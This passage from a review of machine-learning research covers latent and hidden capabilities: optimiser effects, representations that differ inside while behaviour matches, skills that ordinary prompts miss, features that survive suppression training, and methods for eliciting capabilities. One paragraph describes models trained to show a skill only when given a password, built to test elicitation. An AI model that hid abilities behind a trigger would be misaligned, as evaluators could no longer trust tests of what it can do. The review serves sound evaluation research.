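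The counting solution is also flatter, because only one of its neurons is active at a time, while the random neurons partly cancel each other. If one neuron supplies an output of 1, a 1% error in it changes the output by 0.01. If two neurons supply 10 and −9 instead, a 1% error in the first changes the output by 0.1. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution masters the later task from $n$ examples with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 99.9% for ten examples.

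In the experiments on artificial grammar, the network trained to do badly on later tasks had more than twice the curvature of the ordinary one (19.3 against 8.0). This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and the proof covers plain gradient descent with very small steps, while the experiments used a version of Adam. *Nexus* also attributes its gains to a different property, how close together the best weights for each source lie. The optimiser seems to matter, but the evidence that flatness is the reason is weaker. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also reports that different optimisers leave consistent differences in a language model's weights and activity.

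### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025). Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

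Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. One of the pictures, a skull, is drawn by a neural network that evolved this way. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons produce disorderly patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight of the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one weight of the copy distorted the picture.

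The copy might have encoded symmetry in combinations of many neurons, which would make its individual neurons look disorderly. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining the neurons' activity and by changing the weights in random directions, and the difference remained. They suspect that large language models resemble the copy, but this is a guess, because a network that only has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from a general rule about faces.

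Language models can differ inside while behaving alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-sized models that chose the right name to complete a sentence at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose activity, when copied from another prompt, changed the answer to match that prompt in more than 95% of cases. Among models that differed only in their random seed, some needed two heads and others three.

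Such differences can show up when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained both kinds of skull network to open and close the mouth 30 times, using pixels from only part of the picture. The rest of the evolved skull stayed intact, while the copy's face fell apart. The evolved network had no such advantage when the networks were trained to add an arbitrary X to one side. Most of the other changes were made by altering the evolved networks' own weights, which favours those networks, but they also did better on two changes made with an image-editing program.

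### Skills that ordinary prompts do not bring out

A behaviour test shows what a model does with particular prompts, but the model may be able to do more. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, image generators that learn by predicting the noise in a corrupted picture. The training pictures showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures.

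With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tested copies of the model saved during training, either strengthening the component for "blue" in the model's internal activity or exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps but not before, so the methods alone could not have supplied the skill.

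The earlier copies of the model seem to have lacked a good enough part for processing the prompt. When Park and colleagues gave them that part from the end of a successful run, ordinary prompts worked from about step 6,000 too.

The gap between what the model could do and what it did when prompted lasted longer with photographs of celebrities. The training pictures included no women in hats. After 2 million steps, the model still left out the hat when the prompt asked for a woman wearing one, but it drew the hat when researchers changed its internal activity. These are simple visual concepts, and a skill that needs an exaggerated prompt could also be called half-learned. Either way, tests with only ordinary prompts would have underestimated what the model could do.

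### What remains after training suppresses an output

Developers sometimes train a model to stop producing something, and then need to know whether it has lost the ability. Samanta and colleagues studied this in an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs the features from those numbers. Two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions in this four-dimensional space. The team froze the layer that produces the four numbers and trained the output for B towards zero.

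The detection score is the chance that the output for B is higher on an input with B than on one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppression lowered the score to 0.505. Resetting one number, the constant added to the total in B's output unit, raised it to 0.815. The unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative, and the constant had been keeping the total below zero.

Taking the absolute value of the total made the output larger but lowered detection to 0.159, because the unit now responded strongly to A. For good detection, the restored output must also stay low when the feature is absent.

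Feature B survived in this experiment because the earlier layer was frozen. When Samanta and colleagues unfroze that layer and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's strength in the hidden numbers fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025, even though the loss no longer included B's output. B shares the four hidden numbers with the other features, so its signal interferes with their reconstruction, and training removes that interference. When the inputs never contained B, its strength stayed at exactly 0.2000.

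The weakened feature had not completely disappeared. A linear probe scored 0.508, barely better than chance, but a probe made of decision trees scored 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced the decision-tree score to 0.506. The autoencoder is tiny, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models forget in the same way.

### Wider tests

The most direct way to look for unknown skills is to test for more skills. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed models' scores on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks, and found that three factors explained much of the variation: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A few well-chosen tests may therefore predict scores on many others. But they will not reveal a skill that varies independently of the rest, the kind developers are most likely to overlook.

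Testers can also compare a model's results on two tasks that should need the same skill. In April 2025, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list. It succeeded in all three attempts, but failed all three when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. They take this as a sign that the model uses a separate procedure for each task. However, the word task may be harder, since a correct replacement can make the sentence ungrammatical, and three attempts at each task are very few.

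### Bringing out a skill by prompting or fine-tuning

Elicitation means trying to bring out a skill with better prompts or a little training. To compare elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a skill only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. They report in their summary that fine-tuning worked best and that showing a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well. Steering the models' internal activity was not effective, although a similar method had worked for Park and colleagues.

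Fine-tuning is also the method most likely to mislead, because it may teach the skill it was meant to reveal. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a better score after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not show whether the training created the skill or brought out one the model already had.

One way to test whether a model already has an ability is to limit further training so much that it can teach the model very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance missing from a pretrained model. So few weights can store very little information about a task, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability this training brought out.

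Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the examples contributed. Their measure is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model fine-tunes on 100 yes-or-no questions and starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit on each.

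| What happens in training | Sum of losses | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example brings out the skill | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The model learns steadily from all 100 | about 50 bits | 0 | about 50 bits |
| The answers are random | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 |

The random answers serve as a control. A model might memorise all 100 of them, but this would not help it with new questions, so the measure should be near zero, or negative if the model overfits. A clearly positive value means that the examples contained something general to learn, and its size helps to show whether they taught the model a new skill or revealed one it already had. In *Bits That Count*, when a language model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance.

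A small value can still mislead, because some skills are easy to teach. The model may also be learning only which kind of answer the tester wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show the model which is wanted. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, so that learning a format is not mistaken for learning a skill.

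Another check is to give the same examples to a comparable model whose training left out the skill. If that model improves just as quickly, the examples are enough to teach the skill. An untrained network would be a poor comparison because it would also lack the general knowledge needed to learn from the examples.

### Searching the model's internal features

Prompting and fine-tuning both test for a skill that someone has already named. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network's activity into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. This can reveal things that nobody would have thought to list. For example, one small transformer had learned to use a Fourier transform to add numbers whose total wraps round, as on a clock. Researchers understood this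 method only in retrospect.

Single neurons are poor units for analysing a model because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use features found by sparse autoencoders instead, as Rofin and colleagues did for Gemma 2. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that finds features with high fidelity and stability in many kinds of pretrained network. Stability makes it less likely that a feature arose by chance in the search, but researchers still have to work out what the model can do with each feature. An automatic description based on a few example texts may be wrong.

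He and colleagues calculated how many experiments it takes to confirm a claim about a network's internal workings. With an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the average number is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ is the information that each experiment provides against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. At an error rate of 5% and 0.1 nats per experiment, this comes to about 30 experiments. If two networks behave identically and the experiments record only behaviour, $D^*$ is zero and no number of tests will tell them apart. With access to the inside of seven language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, the team confirmed 220 of 223 claims about which components carry out a task. They had to state each claim beforehand, so the method checks discoveries but does not make them.

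A search can also miss features that are present. Methods that look for the largest patterns tend to find easy features, like the single bit in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Most methods also look for features along straight directions, but a linear probe could barely detect the weakened feature in the autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues studied.
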